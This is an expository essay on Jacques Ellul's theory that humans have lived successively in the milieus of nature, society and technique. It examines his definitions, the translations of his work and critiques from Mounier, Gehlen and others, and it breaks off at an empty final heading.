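# Jacques Ellul's three milieus: nature, society and technique

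## What Ellul meant by technique and by a milieu

Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French sociologist, historian of law and Protestant theologian. Most of his sociology concerns what he called *technique*, the whole body of methods that people choose for their efficiency in any field, from engineering to advertising. Late in his career he placed this work in a much longer history. He argued that human beings have lived in three successive *milieus*, or surroundings on which their survival depends. In his account, nature was the milieu of prehistory, organised society was the milieu for roughly the next seven thousand years, and technique has been the milieu since about 1945. The theory depends on what he meant by "technique" and "milieu", neither of which has a settled English translation.

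Ellul taught law at the University of Bordeaux from 1944 to 1980. He told Christianity Today in *Jacques Ellul* (1984) that he developed his work on technique mostly in lectures at the city's Institute of Political Studies, where he also taught Marx. He had read *Capital* in 1930, after his father lost his job in the crash, and he became a Christian in 1932. He would not give up what he had learned from either Marx or Christianity, and his books follow two parallel lines, one sociological and one theological. His friend Bernard Charbonneau, a geography teacher, first drew his attention to technique, which Charbonneau had come to regard in 1934 as the decisive factor of the age. Ellul took his way of framing the question from Marx. In *Perspectives on Our Age*, a book of interviews with Willem Vanderburg, a Canadian academic trained as an engineer, he recalled asking which phenomenon Marx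 would have singled out had he worked in the twentieth century. Capital no longer seemed to him to be the answer, because a Soviet factory and an American one were the same thing.

### Technique

In the interviews, Ellul defines technique as "efficient methods applicable in all areas", whether monetary, economic or athletic. His older and better-known definition, in *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1954), covers all methods, in any field, that people have worked out by reason and that have "absolute efficiency" for a given stage of development. Machines are one part of technique, but even then he thought they were no longer the most important part.

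Sport is his clearest example. A century earlier, he says, each runner had a personal style and improved alone. Now trainers study every gesture on film, correct it, and programme the athlete's food and sleep. This is technique because of the method, not the camera. Seating people at a meeting to raise or lower their influence is also technique, and so is a propaganda campaign. His examples in the 1954 book range from shaving to the Normandy landings to the cremation of deportees, so efficiency in his sense does not imply moral approval.

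Ellul's definition is wide, and he agrees that people have always used techniques, but he distinguishes the technical *operation* from the technical *phenomenon*. An operation is anything done by a method to reach an end, such as hunting, building a hut, picking fruit or programming a computer. The technical phenomenon appears when reason and consciousness intervene in such operations. Using reason, people look for alternatives to the customary way, which at first multiplies the available means. They then rank these means by results until only the most efficient is left. Consciousness is the general awareness of what this procedure can achieve, and it leads people to try it in fields they had left to habit or instinct.

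Ellul illustrates the difference with swords. A smith in Bechuanaland, now Botswana, arrived at the form of a blade without calculation. The French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan later used modern knowledge of weaponry to tabulate the efficiency of Zulu swords and arrows. Such calculation can justify the smith's choice after the fact, but only the table, which depends on it, belongs to the technical phenomenon.

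Ellul dates the change to eighteenth-century Europe. Before then, he says in the interviews, people kept to a technique because of religion or tradition and did not much care whether another was more efficient. His evidence for the date is that the concern with efficiency appeared in several fields at once. State administration, law and science all became more rational in the same period, and Diderot's *Encyclopédie* treated machines as one aspect of a new understanding of human beings and society. If that is right, the Industrial Revolution was only one part of a broader change. The philosopher David Lovekin (2024), in *The True is the Made and the Not Made*, reads Ellul the same way, describing technique as a form of mentality and sociality that began to emerge clearly around 1750.

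Why then? Ellul names five conditions that came together for the first time:

- Population grew, which supplied labour and made people and ideas circulate faster.
- Old social groups broke up in England and France and then in Germany, leaving their members free to take up quite different work.
- Inventors and intellectuals formed a "clear technical intention", the conviction that one system of processes should apply in every domain.
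- Some two hundred and fifty years of small technical improvements had accumulated.
- Commerce had built up enough capital to pay for the new means.

Almost any account of industrialisation could include population, mobility, accumulated skill and capital. The technical intention is more distinctive, but it explains the least because it is nearly the same thing as the technical phenomenon. Ellul suggests that the long accumulation of improvements may help explain this intention, but he doesn't develop the point.

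Ellul's two accounts of the earlier period are also in some tension. In 1954 he wrote that the search for greater efficiency characterises all technical action, and that even a magician regards each rite as the most efficient one available. In the interviews he says that efficiency hardly mattered before the eighteenth century, but offers no cases to support this. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that people always wanted their methods to work but rarely compared them systematically and let the comparison decide. Ellul and Emmanuel Mounier, the philosopher with whom he had helped to launch the personalist movement in the 1930s, disagreed about whether even the shift to systematic comparison was a change in kind.

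### Milieu

Ellul remarks that few people have studied what a milieu is, and he bases his own definition on biology. A milieu is where a creature lives and finds its means of survival, but it also puts the creature in danger. This danger forces the creature to keep changing, so adaptation is never complete, and species that stop adapting die out.

Calling technique a milieu claims much more than calling it a tool. A person picks up a tool for some purpose and afterwards puts it down. Ellul (1980), in *The Technological System*, first published in French in 1977, says that the techniques of traditional societies were scattered, each one a separate *mediation*, something standing between people and a piece of the natural world. Once such mediations multiply and join up, people deal with nature only through them. A city dweller has to understand traffic signals but can leave reading the sky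 to weather forecasters. In Ellul's best example, a town drinks from plants that purify polluted water or desalt seawater. The inhabitants now depend on these plants for what they used to get from rivers and rain, and they face a new danger, because a shortage will come from a breakdown at a plant and not from a drought.

In a separate chapter of the same book, Ellul also calls technique the most important *factor* in modern life, which is a different claim from calling it a milieu. An analyst identifies such a factor by comparing social problems and asking what accounts for most of them. Ellul argues, for example, that technique explains both the growth of the state and the declining power of politicians. A reader could accept this and still believe that people live in society, with technique as the strongest influence on it. The claim that technique is a milieu concerns what people depend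 on, what endangers them and what they have to adapt to, so it needs evidence about those things, not just evidence that technique shapes the civil service.

He adds that people inside the technical milieu have trouble seeing it. When asked about television, they say they can always switch it off. Ellul replies that their acquaintances will talk about last night's programme, that television supplies part of the knowledge their jobs require, and that after a day of dull, repetitive work they have little else to relax with. Switching off the set would not change how life is arranged around television. The 1977 book makes a similar point about cars. Experts blame speed for many accidents, and manufacturers could fit engines that cannot exceed sixty-five miles an hour. Hardly anyone considers this, he says, because once fast cars are possible the public wants them. In a 1983 essay on ethics,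 excerpted in The Frailest Thing's *Jacques Ellul on Technique As An Obstacle To Ethics* (2018), he concludes that the moral question has to be about the whole system rather than any particular technical object.

This blindness does not seem to be part of what makes something a milieu, since Ellul says prehistoric people needed no theory to recognise the challenge of a cave bear, whereas recognising the challenge of technique takes a long intellectual effort. The idea is also risky for his argument. At the end of *The Technological System* he writes that people have no place outside technique from which to judge it, and someone who believes that can dismiss almost any disagreement as a symptom of this blindness. But he did not think the difficulty was absolute, and in his foreword to the American edition of the 1954 book he called awareness of technical necessity the first act of freedom.

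### From two milieus to three

For most of his career Ellul worked with two milieus. In the 1954 book the technical milieu absorbs the natural one, much as a hydroelectric scheme takes a waterfall into its pipes. In his essay "The Technological Order", published in the journal *Technology and Culture* in 1962, he wrote that technique had "supplanted the old milieu, viz., that of nature". He treated society as something that technique transformed, and did not give it a period of its own as the milieu of human life.

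By 1977 he was close to the later scheme. In *The Technological System* he names nature and society together as the traditional environments of human history, and he treats technique's effect on both as the same process. Technique replaces a complex natural mechanism with a simpler artificial one, just as bureaucracy replaces the complex relations of a traditional society with simplified ones. But he calls "nature" and "society" schematic terms, and at one point he puts both under the heading of "the natural world". He still describes historical change in two stages: people once lived in a natural environment and now live in a technical one. He calls the city intermediate between the natural and the technical because of its character, with its disorder and wasted corners, and doesn't treat it as a period of history.

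In *Perspectives on Our Age* Ellul corrects this. Humanity did not pass directly from the natural milieu to the technical one, he says, because there have been "not two, but three successive milieus". He calls the theory "entirely new". If society was itself a milieu, politics and war are its characteristic problems and dangers, and a later milieu can push them into second place. Ellul draws this conclusion about politics. He could not have drawn it from his 1962 scheme, in which nature was the only earlier milieu, which would make politics and war things people have always done, with or without modern technique.

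It is harder to say when Ellul first reached the idea. Vanderburg interviewed him in 1979 for a Canadian radio series that aired that autumn. Ellul then helped turn the transcripts into a book, published in 1981, and expanded some points at Vanderburg's request. The book mentions the war between Iraq and Iran, which began in September 1980, so he was still adding material that month or later. He may have described the three milieus in the 1979 interviews or added the passage afterwards. Either way, the third milieu entered his published work between 1977 and 1981.

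### The texts and their translations

Ellul gives fuller accounts in two other works. "Nature, Technique and Artificiality", an essay for philosophers of technology, appeared in 1980 in the third volume of *Research in Philosophy and Technology*, an annual edited by Paul Durbin and published by JAI Press. *Ce que je crois* (Paris, 1987) is a personal statement of belief that includes the history of the milieus alongside theology. Eerdmans published Geoffrey W. Bromiley's English translation, *What I Believe*, in 1989, and the magazine *Plough* has reprinted a passage from it, on God's silence in the rich, technically powerful West, as *A God Incognito*. The French version of the interviews is *Ellul par lui-même*.

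*La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954) attracted little attention in France. Aldous Huxley recommended it to a research centre in Santa Barbara, where John Wilkinson, a member of staff, translated it. Alfred A. Knopf, who had taken to calling the project "Knopf's folly", published the translation in 1964. Wilkinson put "Technological" in the title but kept "technique" in the text. Joachim Neugroschel, translating *The Technological System*, followed American usage and, with Ellul's permission, wrote "technology" throughout. The 1981 edition of Vanderburg's interviews also uses "technology", but Vanderburg restored "technique" in the second edition, whose preface dates from 2004. Two accurate quotations of the same sentence can therefore use different words for Ellul's central term.

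Ellul wanted to keep the word "technique" in English. He explains that in French a car engine belongs to *technique*, while *technologie* is the study of engines, just as sociology is the study of society. The English word "technology" blurs that distinction and makes readers think of machines. In Neugroschel's translation, Ellul writes that technology mediates between people, which immediately brings the telephone to mind. The telephone is on Ellul's list, but so are teaching methods and group dynamics, which an English reader would hardly call technology.

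"Environment", Neugroschel's usual word for *milieu*, causes a different problem. In English it tends to mean either nature in need of protection or whatever surrounds a person, and neither sense includes the dependence and danger in Ellul's definition. "Social environment" is worse because it suggests family and neighbours, while Ellul means organised society as the thing that keeps people alive. "Milieu" is safer but can still be misread, because Ellul also uses it in the ordinary sense in the same interviews. For example, he calls the docks of Bordeaux, where he spent his free days as a boy, an astonishing milieu for a child.

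## Ellul's account of the three milieus

Like Ellul, Georges Friedmann and some other French sociologists called technique a milieu, but Ellul complains in the interviews in *Perspectives on Our Age* that none of them had drawn all the consequences. He starts from the city, which he describes as glass, steel, cement and concrete, with almost nothing alive in it except people. City dwellers meet nature on holiday, and even then they take their radios and television sets along. To explain how people came to live like this, he goes back to prehistory and covers the whole history in a few pages.

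### Nature and society

Ellul assigns the natural milieu to prehistory, before any organised society existed. Nature fed people, who lived by hunting and gathering, but it was also their main source of danger, including poisons, wild animals, barren land and shortages. He says contact with nature was immediate, meaning nothing stood between the human group and its surroundings. People looked for something that would let them get the best out of nature and protect them from the rest, and they found it in society.

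The social milieu began some seven thousand years ago, and for Ellul it coincides with history in the ordinary sense. Organisation gave people the strength to tame much of nature with techniques, but they stayed close to the land, with town and country in balance. Their techniques remained instruments and did not spread into everything. Ellul's posthumous book *Theology and Technique* suggests one reason. In a passage quoted by its translator, Christian Roy, in the Ellul Forum (2019), Ellul says that people who lived in a sacred universe could not use their techniques anywhere or in any way they liked.

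The main dangers now came from society. Ellul's chief example is war, which he calls an invention of societies. People also had to settle, through politics, who should rule, how to share work and wealth, how information should circulate and how to keep groups from falling apart. Epidemics continued, but Ellul considers them less serious than the dangers inherent in society. This is hard to believe as a statement about deaths, since the Black Death killed a larger share of Europe's people than any medieval war. It is more plausible as a claim about which problems people organised their common life around.

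### The technical milieu

Ellul dates the technical milieu to about 1945, two centuries after the technical phenomenon, because that is when technique became dominant. He says the industrial world still dominated in the 1930s, although new trends had appeared. Rasmusson (2011) describes the change in the same way in *Teknikens fångar* ("Prisoners of Technique"), a Swedish introduction to Ellul. Industrialisation prepared the ground, and technique began to take over most areas of life around the middle of the century. People now depend on technique for everything from food and clothing to knowledge and media, and it is also the source of the great threats, from environmental damage to the weakening of democracy.

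For Ellul, the chief danger is that technique has no self-regulation. When a fertiliser, a working method or a chemical does harm, people could go back to the source and change how they use it. He says that they never do. They let the harm develop, on the pretext that nobody has fully demonstrated it, and then introduce another technique to repair the damage. The repair enlarges the system that produced the problem. "Never" is too strong, but the pattern he describes is real enough. His other example is nuclear power. Its early supporters thought they could give up the bombs and keep the energy, and then found that the plants were dangerous too. (He goes on to call every nuclear plant a potential atomic bomb, which is wrong, since a power reactor cannot explode like one.)

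Technique also threatens people's sense of themselves. Ellul speaks of a "suppression of the subject", meaning that it makes no difference who performs a technical act. For example, everyone who has learned to drive correctly drives the same way. He also speaks of a "suppression of meaning", because means multiply until people lose sight of what the means are for.

According to Ellul, people respond to the technical milieu in two ways. They *imitate* technique, as administrators do when they reorganise their offices to suit the computer. They also *compensate* for it, because nobody can live in a wholly rational world, any more than an astronaut can live in space without equipment. He counts Pop Art, sexual liberation and ardent religious sects as compensations, and he explains the Iranian revolution as a flight into mysticism from the Shah's rapid modernisation. Compensation makes the technical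 milieu bearable, which helps keep people in it. Ellul compares this with the function Marx attributed to religion under capitalism.

Ellul says that every phenomenon in modern society either imitates technique or compensates for it. These two categories are too broad, because they can explain almost anything. Cold, abstract painting counts as imitation and Pop Art as compensation, and it is hard to think of a painting that would be evidence against his claim. But Ellul did sometimes let events change his mind. Before the French revolt of 1968, he thought people were so trapped in the technical system that they had no resources left, but afterwards he decided they were less conditioned than he had supposed.

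Ellul's best evidence that technique now stands between people and society comes from new industries in the Third World. Workers leave their families for the city, where they earn their own wages. They no longer depend on the head of the family or on the tribe, and they escape the group's control. Ellul adds that the group's customs had been their only morality, and that they have not had centuries, as Europeans did, to develop an individual one. That is a sweeping claim about every traditional society, but the point about wages is the kind of evidence his definition of a milieu requires. An economist might reply that the labour market has replaced the family here, and that technique is only one of the causes.

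### How one milieu replaces another

Ellul describes the change from nature to society in four steps:

1. Nature keeps people alive and also endangers them.
2. People find a means of defence, organised society, and put it between themselves and nature.
3. The defence works. The group grows stronger, gradually dominates nature and comes to live through its own organisation.
4. Society is now what people depend on, and it produces dangers of its own, which become more important than the old ones.

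The second step of this pattern fits the change from society to technique less well than the later steps do. In his passage on the milieus, Ellul does not say that people developed technique to protect themselves from war or bad rulers. They already had techniques, which they used mostly on nature. Lovekin, summarising the 1954 book, says that even magical techniques manipulated people's surroundings so that adversaries became allies. On this reading, technique began as another defence against nature and took over society as it grew.

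One could restore the symmetry between Ellul's two transitions by arguing that people may have adopted some techniques as a defence against the failures of society. The problems he assigns to the social period include the circulation of information and the cohesion of groups, and modern techniques of communication, organisation and propaganda deal with those problems. This repair seems reasonable to me, but Ellul's argument for a repeated mechanism is still stronger for the first transition than for the second.

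Ellul argues that technique kept growing after it had met the needs it began with because it augments itself. Engineers combine existing techniques into new ones, often without any scientific discovery. People still make every decision, but those in a position to decide have been used to technique since childhood and believe that only technique matters. The system quickly discards decisions that do not promote its growth. Ellul calls this the autonomy of technique, and it does not require machines that run themselves.

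Ellul's theology contains a similar reversal. In the same issue of the Ellul Forum, G. P. Wagenfuhr describes Ellul's reading of the biblical exodus, in which God frees Israel from Egypt and gives it a law as the foundation of its freedom. Israel later raises the law above God, and the law becomes a new bondage. Wagenfuhr is writing about freedom, not the milieus, so this is not evidence for the historical theory, but it suggests why Ellul would expect a means of liberation to become a constraint.

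Ellul says that the technical milieu has "actually replaced society", but he also denies that a new milieu eliminates the one before it. Typhoons and earthquakes still happen, and so do wars and dictatorships. He uses "replaced" to mean, first, that people now deal with the older milieu through the newer one. In the historical period they dealt with nature as members of a society, whereas technique now mediates their relations with society and, less directly, with nature. Second, the problems of the older milieu have become secondary, and he calls them "obsolete".

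Ellul's claim about access is much easier to defend than his claim about politics. Almost nobody in a rich country gets food or news without technique, but it doesn't follow that political problems have become secondary. Ellul argues that every regime controls the same technical structures and that every politician depends on experts, who prepare the files before a decision and carry it out afterwards. He concludes that even whether a system should be democratic matters less than the difficulties that technique raises. But he also says that technique aggravates political problems by giving the state more power than any earlier authority had. If so, it seems to matter more than before who controls the state.

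### A drought in each milieu

Ellul does not follow a single danger through all three milieus, but a drought can serve as an illustration.

Suppose a band of hunter-gatherers lives along a river and the rains fail. Plants die and the animals leave. The band does not have enough stored food to last until the next rains. It can follow the animals, and it can perform a ritual to bring back the rain. (Lovekin remarks that people do not blame the ritual when a rain dance fails.) The main danger is the drought itself.

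In a farming kingdom on the same river, farmers bring part of each harvest to a granary, and a ruler decides when to open it. Whether the same drought kills anyone depends on whether officials filled the granary in good years, who gets grain first, and whether hungry neighbours invade. A family could starve even when the granary is full. The farmers still need rain, but in a dry year they get their food through the ruler, and the main dangers are bad government and war.

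In the technical milieu the valley has reservoirs, electric pumps, seasonal forecasts and a power grid. Farmers choose their crops by the forecast and irrigate when the rain fails, and people in the towns may learn about the drought from the news. But the fields now cover more land than the river could water unaided, and hardly anyone keeps a year's grain at home. The main danger is that the technical system will break down or exhaust its own supply. If the grid fails during a hot month, the pumps stop and the crops die. Even if it holds, the pumps may still drain the groundwater, a strain that Lovekin also mentions. Farmers then drill deeper wells and buy stronger pumps, which is the kind of repair that worries Ellul. Officials still have to share out the water, but they rely on engineers' models to do it.

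Jerónimo, Garcia and Mitcham (2013), in *Jacques Ellul and the Technological Society in the 21st Century*, make a related point about artificiality, one of the seven traits Ellul attributes to modern technique. As people construct more of their surroundings, they become responsible for maintaining more of them, which they never had to do for natural things such as rain.

The example of the valley clearly shows the change in access. It can't show which danger is greatest, because a government might neglect the grid or cut off water to a rebellious district, which would make the danger political again.

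### Why the succession is not progress

Ellul does not see the sequence as progress, even though each milieu protects people from something that used to kill them. He argues that people exchange one set of dangers for another and never reach a final adaptation. He also points to what he calls the *ambivalence* of technique. Every new technique has good and bad effects that nobody can fully separate, and some of the bad ones appear only long afterwards, so people cannot keep the gains and discard the losses.

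Ellul argues that technique depends on people holding certain values, including work and material happiness. Earlier societies did not treat work as a value. For two centuries, people in the West have worked more than those in any previous society, always with the promise that technique would eventually do the work for them. Over the same period, they came to think of happiness as a supply of consumer goods. Someone who calls the technical milieu an improvement because it produces more goods is therefore judging it by a standard that arose along with it.

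I think this argument works against only some measures of progress. Parents wanted their children to survive long before modern technique. If far more children survive in the technical milieu, that is an improvement by a standard that people in all three milieus could have accepted. Ellul can reply that the same milieu has produced new ways to kill everyone's children at once, but then he is weighing gains against losses, and either could be greater.

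His rejection of progress also has a religious source, which does not depend on such a balance. Gervais (2010), in *Hombre, Dios e Historia segun Jacques Ellul*, traces it to Ellul's reading of Ecclesiastes, published in the same year as *Ce que je crois*. Ellul takes from Ecclesiastes, as a first piece of evidence, that "there is no progress". Gervais (2012), in *Temporalité et transcendance dans la pensée de Jacques Ellul*, distinguishes three levels of time in Ellul's thought, human, natural and divine, and concludes that Ellul rules out any progress for humanity. In the passage on God's silence in *What I Believe*, Ellul also writes that God comes to people in their weakness, which suggests that a society does not come closer to God by becoming more powerful.

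The succession of milieus is not a decline from a golden age. The natural milieu had poisons and famines, and Rasmusson reports that Ellul did not want to return to a time before the technological society. Ellul was harsher about the founding of cities. As Roy explains in the Ellul Forum, his theology treats the biblical city as an act of disobedience, a declaration of independence from God. Charbonneau, an agnostic, seems to have thought that people expelled into a hostile world had little choice but to build shelter against it, and were therefore entitled to do so. His view fits better with the sociological account, in which society begins as self-defence.

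### "Nature, Technique and Artificiality"

In his 1980 essay, Ellul instead divides the world into the natural and the artificial, and argues that human beings have belonged to the artificial from the start. Anyanwu (2024), in *Jacques Ellul and Arnold Gehlen on the Anthropology of the Natural*, finds three lines of argument in the essay.

One argument concerns human origins. People differ from other animals in that they make tools, speak and work, and Ellul says that language is as artificial as a tool. Work upsets the balance of the natural environment, and any new balance depends partly on what people want and what means they have. The next argument is about morality. The rule against killing has no basis in nature, so people make something artificial when they adopt it and when they found institutions on such rules. The last argument is biblical. Ellul finds no fixed human nature in scripture.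 In Genesis, people name the animals and till the ground, and being made in the image of God does not give them a nature, because God is not a nature.

It follows that nobody can condemn modern techniques simply for being artificial. According to the essay, nature offers no model of good conduct and is the realm of necessity, whereas the artificial expresses human freedom. But Ellul thinks nature sets limits that people cannot exceed and survive. He also thinks a totally artificial world would reduce people to guinea pigs or put them in the "condition of astronauts", because they remain creatures of flesh and blood.

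Ellul's remedy is a different kind of artifice. Anyanwu explains that, in Ellul's view, people used a first level of the artificial to master nature and now need a "second level" to master what they have made. This second level would be an ethics that people invent together, which would include voluntary limits on consumption and population and reject the idea that freedom means having no limits.

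This account does not fully match the one in the interviews. In the essay, as Anyanwu presents it, institutions and machines are both artificial, so the passage from society to technique is a change within the artificial world. In the theory of the three milieus, that passage is as great a break as the one from nature to society. The accounts also disagree about prehistory. If toolmaking and language made people human, then tools and words always stood between humans and nature, and contact was never strictly immediate. Ellul could answer, in line with *The Technological System*, that a few scattered tools do not amount to a milieu. "Immediate" would then be a matter of degree, and the boundary between the first two milieus might be too.

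The essay is also more hopeful about artifice, calling it a road to freedom, while the interviews emphasise the dependence that follows. A passage from *What I Believe*, quoted in the blog post *Jacques Ellul Christian Anarchist* (2014), addresses both freedom and dependence. Ellul objects that schools prepare the young to handle computers but teach them only the language and reasoning that computers require. He asks readers to distinguish "what we want to keep and what we are ready to lose", and to welcome legitimate human development while rejecting whatever dehumanises. In the essay he had asked people to set limits on what they do, and by 1987 he was also asking which parts of their humanity they would refuse to give up.

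## Whether technique has replaced nature and society

Some critics of Ellul's history point out that people have always made things, and deny that modern technique differs in kind from what came before. Others accept the difference but deny that technique has replaced nature or society, since people still live under the weather and under governments. Another complaint is that no evidence could decide between Ellul and his critics.

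### Break or continuity

According to Ellul, Emmanuel Mounier saw only a difference of degree between a flint arrowhead and the atomic bomb. The blog post *The Difference between Yesterday's Technology and Today's* (2016) quotes Ellul's reply from the interviews that "there was a qualitative change" between the two. In other words, a large enough increase in quantity produces a new quality, an idea Marx took from Hegel.

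Mounier (1959) had a more general reason for distrusting such breaks. In *La petite peur du XXe siècle* ("The Little Fear of the Twentieth Century"), a volume of lectures from 1946 to 1948, he warns that anyone can pick a moment, such as the Renaissance, the French Revolution or the arrival of Western technique, and describe history from then on as a decline towards catastrophe. He also jokes that an official booklet he received on his wedding day put the end of the Roman Empire in 395, which would have greatly surprised the Romans of that year. The example supports Ellul a little, since it suggests that people can live through a great change without noticing, but it is also a reason not to rely too heavily on 1945 as a dividing date.

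The warning about slopes weakens the three milieus less than it weakens most histories of technology, because Ellul doesn't present them as a decline. Mounier himself also finds that people's fears differed in kind. The first Christians, and many people around the year 1000, expected the end of the world as a fulfilment, and in the eleventh century they built churches in readiness. People in the twentieth century feared plain annihilation, which early tools such as the arrowhead had never given anyone grounds to fear.

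Still, the arrowhead and the bomb are poor examples for this argument because both are objects, while Ellul's 1954 claim was about a way of thinking, the technical intention. The Ellul Forum (2013) notes that he was breaking with the habit of finding technology in every culture. Both men could be right, since Mounier's point is about weapons and Ellul's is about the intention.

A new milieu requires techniques that have become interconnected, as well as an intention. Willem Vanderburg's first preface to Ellul's interviews compares this to water, whose properties cannot be deduced from those of hydrogen and oxygen because something new appears when they combine. A historian could date the change by looking for when pumps, power grids and computers came to depend on one another.

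Anyanwu argues for continuity on different grounds. Ellul claimed that ancient and modern techniques have nothing in common, yet he also traced the modern worship of technique to "man's ancestral worship" of his own handiwork. Anyanwu concludes that people have made an artificial nature for themselves since antiquity, and that only its sophistication varies. Anyanwu is right that ancient and modern techniques have something in common, but this doesn't show that making an artificial nature has always had the same consequences. People have also lent each other things since antiquity, yet an economy that runs on credit is very different from neighbours lending grain.

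The German philosopher and sociologist Arnold Gehlen (1904–1976) gives the most fundamental argument for continuity. He calls the human being a *Mängelwesen*, a deficient being, because it has weak instincts, no specialised organs and no environment to which its body is adapted. He argues that humans can therefore survive only by changing their surroundings. Their tools strengthen their organs, replace them or spare them effort, and their institutions make up for their weak instincts. Humans have lived in this "second nature" from the beginning, so an artificial environment is natural to them.

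Gehlen's view rules out the immediate contact with nature that Ellul assigned to prehistory, as Ellul's 1980 essay nearly did. But the three periods can be restated in Gehlen's terms, without the contrast between nature and artifice. Human beings have always survived by artificial means, first mainly by hunting gear and lore, then by granaries, laws and armies, and now by power grids and water plants. Gehlen recognised two major thresholds, settled farming and industrialisation, which fall roughly where Ellul's do. However, Gehlen's anthropology blurs the line between society and technique, since institutions and tools make up for the same deficiency.

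Gehlen and Ellul also disagree about why people make artificial things. Gehlen thought they have to, whereas Ellul argued in 1980 that they do so because they are free. Gehlen still thought people could degenerate among their own techniques, and he recommended institutions, education and a certain ascetic distance.

### Replacement or layering

Ellul sometimes wrote as if nature were about to vanish. In the 1980 essay he expected the natural environment to disappear soon, and he imagined artificial northern lights that would abolish the night. Neither has happened.

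Ellul's more careful position is that the older milieus survive but are subordinate. Gregory Wagenfuhr, in his chapter of the volume by Jerónimo and colleagues, extends this to later milieus. He argues that society and technique already existed in prehistory, but that people encountered them through nature. Since no milieu disappears on this account, a critic of Ellul has to show that nature or society still dominates, not just that forests and parliaments still exist.

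Climate change is the best test case for nature. Technique produces the greenhouse gases, and nearly everything people know about the warming comes from instruments and models. Both facts support Ellul's view. But how much heat a tonne of carbon dioxide traps does not depend on anyone's methods. Ellul admitted in the 1980 essay that nature sets limits, and this weakens his argument more than he seems to have noticed. Even if people reach nature only through technique, they cannot choose how much of it they can use up. "Subordinate" is therefore a fairly good description of people's access to nature but a poor one of its limits.

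Wagenfuhr replies to the environmentalists that "being green" has come to mean recycling and driving fuel-efficient cars, which are themselves technical activities meant to keep technical progress going. He argues that people who have to make a conscious effort to preserve nature, and who call it the great *outdoors*, already live somewhere else. This is a perceptive remark about how people think of nature, but the objection was about what nature can do to them. He adds that any movement truly opposed to technique will be subverted or turn into propaganda, which means that no kind of environmentalism could count against his view.

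The objection from society is that states, firms and classes still decide what technique is for. Elwell (2026) admires Ellul, but his *Technique and Control* supplies much of the material for this objection. He reads Ellul through Max Weber, the German sociologist who described how calculated, goal-directed action was displacing custom and values. In Elwell's account, the leading actors are large organisations, above all governments and corporations. They develop advertising and propaganda to make people serve their goals, and they are best placed to exploit surveillance and computing. Elwell traces their growth back to the beginning of civilisation and says it sped up markedly from about 1500 and has been explosive since 1945. A reader could accept all of this and conclude that 1945 marked an acceleration within the social milieu.

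Nuclear power shows how hard it is to choose between the two readings. *Technological Pessimism* (Wauzzinski, 1994) uses it to illustrate Ellul's claim that the state coordinates technique. The American government paid for the research on splitting the atom and then for the "Atoms for Peace" programme, and at the Hanford site in Washington State it had to use more technique to clean up the waste. But the government wanted the bomb because it was at war, and Ellul calls war the typical danger of the social milieu. Ellul could answer that once one great power had the weapon, the others had little choice but to acquire it. That is true, but they had little choice because they were rivals.

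Ellul has a general answer to such cases. He argues in the interviews that technical functions have reshaped social classes, and his definition of technique includes methods of organisation. On this view, a modern ministry or corporation is already a part of technique, so when it directs research, one part of technique is directing another.

This answer comes close to being true by definition. If a ministry counts as technique as soon as it works efficiently, then society has "given way" to technique partly because Ellul has reclassified the ministries. To make this a substantive finding, he would need cases in which efficiency conflicts with an organisation's own purposes and prevails. Such cases are hard even to describe, because efficiency depends on a purpose. Elwell points out that companies measure it by profit, and that it matters a great deal whether they look at the short or the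 long term. A farming method that doubles the harvest but ruins the soil in twenty years is efficient for a tenant on a short lease and disastrous for the owner. People still fight over who chooses the measure of efficiency.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, whom Wauzzinski cites, gives Ellul better support. In *The New Industrial State* he argued that the more complex a technology is, the more capital and specialised labour a firm must commit to it, and the more the firm must manage its customers' wants to recover the money. The firm is still in charge, but its technology has narrowed what it can sensibly do.

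Vanderburg defends only "a measure of autonomy", which fits Galbraith's picture. People create technique and technique changes people, and he speaks of autonomy where the second influence is more decisive. This version leaves room for states and firms to steer technique, but it depends on which influence is stronger, and nobody has proposed a way to measure that. Jerónimo and colleagues report that scholars have largely abandoned the language of autonomy in favour of *social construction*, the view that social groups shape what technologies become, although the idea of autonomy still seems true to many high-tech workers. Jerónimo and colleagues also compare technique with the medieval church, which could be called autonomous because it had power over so many other institutions. The comparison suits a layered theory, but it also suggests that such power can be resisted, since kings quarrelled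 with popes and sometimes won.

### Whether anything could count against the scheme

Elwell calls technological determinism a "standard charge" against Ellul. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* recalls a conference whose editor hoped to put technology under the control of reason. Ellul, who sent an essay but did not attend, doubted that this was still possible, and this doubt makes the charge easy to understand.

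Wauzzinski accepted the charge of determinism until he read Ellul's theology, and then came to think it superficial. In the theology, Ellul sets human freedom against technical necessity and refuses to resolve the tension. Darrell Fasching makes a similar defence in The Ellul Forum's *René Girard & Jacques Ellul* (2005). He says Ellul's sociology traces the causes that determine people's lives, while freedom comes from outside, from God, through faith and hope. This clears Ellul of being a determinist, but a reader without his faith will find that the sociology leaves as little room for freedom as before.

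Vanderburg has an answer that requires no theology. He thinks Ellul's criticism works like a thermostat, which constantly compares a room's temperature with the one people want. Such criticism is not an attack on technique, and it would be pointless if the outcome were fixed. Wagenfuhr adds that Ellul's "necessity" is not fate, because human beings alone are responsible for moving from one milieu to the next.

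Ellul describes an overwhelming tendency that people or God may interrupt at any time. This makes his theory more humane than strict determinism, but also much harder for events to disprove, because he doesn't claim that any particular outcome must happen.

Vanderburg writes in his 2004 preface that an interpretation on this scale "cannot be tested experimentally", and that the quantitative methods of the social sciences can't confirm it either. But people can act on the best interpretation available. If later events turn out as it led them to expect, the events confirm it "in a small way", and if events contradict it, they have to think again.

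That is a reasonable rule, and most historians follow something like it. But it is useful only if people write down beforehand what they expect, and Vanderburg is less careful about this. He says that the preceding decades had "amply confirmed" Ellul and that technique could explain even the most recent world events, but he names no event that would have counted against Ellul. Ellul's categories of imitation and compensation have the same fault.

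Two of Ellul's followers disagree about what his scheme implies, which shows how loosely it can be applied. The French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard described a *postmodern* condition in which people no longer believe in grand narratives of history and make do with many small ones. Fasching thinks Ellul was describing the shift to this kind of society. Wagenfuhr, relying on some of the same books, calls the idea of postmodernity a dangerous myth. In his view, the small narratives are superficial in an increasingly uniform technical world, where people of any creed or nation use the same devices in the same way. Lyotard would expect differences in belief to keep mattering. Wagenfuhr can call any difference that survives superficial, so he needs to say in advance which differences would count as evidence against his view.

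### The sacred, festivals and metaphors

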